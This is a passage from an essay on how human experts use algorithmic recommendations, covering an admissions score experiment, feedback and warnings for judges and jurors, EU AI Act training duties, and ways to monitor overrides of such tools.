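Two equally accurate algorithms can disagree about the same person. If a decision-maker accepts whichever score she sees, the person's outcome depends on a programmer's arbitrary choice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens at a highly selective American university.

Researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, using grades, essays, activities and other parts of the application. They trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. Each model gave applicants a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the staff, who didn't know which model it came from.

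The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. Staff admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower. The difference was 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects admissions.

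That conclusion may be too strong. The data are compatible with an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, and because so few applicants get in, that would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

The study's breakdown by the size of the disagreement also seems to contain an error. Where the first model gave the higher score, the listed effects have the opposite sign from the difference between the admission rates beside them. For example, when that model's score was three points higher, staff admitted 5.3% of applicants after seeing the higher score and 1.6% after seeing the lower one, but the study lists the effect as negative.

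Correcting the signs reveals a difference among the roughly 7,900 applicants whose scores were two to six points apart. Staff admitted about 4.2% when they saw the higher score and 3.1% when they saw the lower one, a difference with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Nobody planned this grouping in advance, and the effect reverses among applicants whose scores were five points apart. The result therefore doesn't prove that the scores swayed the staff, but it does make the finding of no effect less secure.

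Even if the staff resisted arbitrary differences between scores, that doesn't show they could spot a wrong score. Lee and colleagues point out that the staff might have ignored the scores altogether, or used them while allowing for small differences. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject, so strictly speaking the staff had nothing to override.

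Each file showed only one score, so the staff never saw how uncertain the scores were. A direct test of showing that uncertainty would give staff one score for half of the applicants and both scores for the other half. If showing both scores worked, staff would rely on them less when they disagreed and no less when they agreed.

### Explanations and feedback

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) asked whether algorithmic advice has the same problem. In an online experiment, they gave 1,263 people an estimation task with help from an algorithm and found that participants couldn't verify how good the algorithm was.

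The researchers then tried two remedies. When they explained how the algorithm worked, participants became better at recognizing its bias but made worse decisions. When they revealed the correct answer after every round, decisions improved.

One possible explanation for both results is that people had no way to check individual pieces of advice. Someone who learns that an algorithm is biased may trust it less even when it is right. The experiments with highlighted gendered words, described earlier, had much the same result. People who see the correct answer, by contrast, can tell how far off the advice and their own guess were.

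Feedback doesn't always help. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' follow-up on Florida defendants, learning each outcome didn't change how people used the advice, though only 20 people took part. People may learn more slowly from yes-or-no outcomes than from numerical ones, because a prediction of 30% risk isn't necessarily wrong if the defendant commits a crime.

Real decision-makers face a harder problem, because they see only some of the outcomes. A judge never learns whether someone she jailed would have come back to court. In the mid-Atlantic city, slightly more than half of the overrides were harsher than the recommendation, so judges there could not have learned from most of their overrides.

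This lopsided feedback could make decisions worse, because a judge who learns only from her mistaken releases will tend to become too strict. A court could reduce the problem by reporting rates instead of single cases. Suppose a judge usually jails defendants who have no phone number. The court could tell her that other judges released 200 such defendants last year and that 170 of them returned to court and were not rearrested. She would learn how the kind of defendant she rarely releases behaves after release, and this might also weaken a false stereotype.

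### Warnings and training

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk tool at sentencing only if they also received written warnings about it. The warnings say, for example, that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. The participants judged 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also didn't get better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer language didn't help, and neither did telling participants the tool was often wrong.

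These participants were members of the public, and judges might react differently. But a general warning seems unlikely to improve anyone's choice of which recommendations to override. If the algorithm is usually right, a warning that makes people reject more recommendations without helping them identify the bad ones will mostly add mistaken overrides.

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. If institutions meet this requirement with a notice on the screen, the notice has the same limitation. A specific warning should help more. A caseworker who reads "This score doesn't account for anything after March" knows to check whether the claimant lost a job in April, and to rely on the score if nothing has changed.

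There is little evidence on whether training helps. Virginia's sentencing tool had the most influence in its first two years, possibly because the effect of the judges' training later wore off. But Virginia didn't randomly choose which judges to train, and using a weak tool more wasn't obviously an improvement. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations seemed to make people's choices somewhat less stereotypical, but this didn't show that they had learned to resist a prejudiced AI.

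The EU's AI Act originally required organizations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, they now only have to take measures to help staff develop it, because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies. Article 26 still separately requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify what they should learn. Practice on past cases with known outcomes would probably be more useful than a lecture on how algorithms work, since it would give trainees the kind of feedback that helped in Biermann and colleagues' experiment.

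### Monitoring the overrides

An institution can also record and analyze overrides. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to do this and to use patterns of disagreement to improve the system and its rules. For example, if caseworkers keep rejecting a tool's advice about seasonal workers, the tool may be handling irregular income incorrectly. The same records could reveal an official who rejects lenient advice mainly in foreigners' cases.

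The AI Act would only partly help with this. Article 26 requires organizations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short to find out whether a defendant reoffends within two or three years, and the logs may not include the person's final decision. But the 2026 amendments allow organizations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Organizations need such data to check whether overrides disadvantage an ethnic group.

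Even complete records of overrides can mislead, as the identical records of Judges Adams and Baker showed. To tell such judges apart, a court has to know what each would have done without the advice. It could ask judges for a provisional decision before showing them the recommendation, or hide the recommendation in a randomly chosen tenth of cases.

An institution could also use the method from the admissions experiment, which doesn't deprive anybody of advice. It would randomly show staff one of two equally accurate scores and check whether they respond more to a favorable score for some groups than for others. Lee and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant effect in any demographic group, although they could have missed small differences.

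Monitoring individuals is riskier, because most people override too seldom for a fair assessment. Suppose a caseworker's overrides are right 60% of the time, which makes them worthwhile if wrongly overriding the algorithm is as bad as wrongly following it. After ten overrides, there is about a one-in-six chance that fewer than half were right. A manager who reprimands everyone with such a record will punish many good caseworkers, and the others will learn that following the algorithm is safer.

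Penalizing overrides would discourage justified ones along with careless ones. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty first eliminates the overrides people are least sure about, and many of those are correct. The harm could be greatest where only one kind of mistake comes to light. If a court reviews only overrides that ended in a new crime, it will punish judges for releasing people against the recommendation but miss the cases where they detained someone needlessly.

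Monitoring can also make people override too often. In Almog's study, freelancers followed an AI less, and made more mistakes, when they knew an evaluator would see how often they had relied on it. An agency might get a similar result if it tried to prevent automation bias by publishing how often each official agrees with the algorithm.

A better design would have reviewers check a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the advice, without seeing what the algorithm had recommended. They would judge each decision by what the caseworker could have known at the time, not by how it turned out. Caseworkers could then no longer avoid criticism simply by following the algorithm, and a careful override wouldn't count against them just because it ended badly. This should reduce the burden of overriding and the fear of blame, though nobody seems to have tested the full design.

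People may also respond to monitoring by exercising their discretion elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a large police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organization. A prosecutor who knows that the court counts overrides could choose a different charge before the tool calculates its score, and a caseworker could record a claimant's income differently. The tool would then recommend what they wanted, and the record would show no override.
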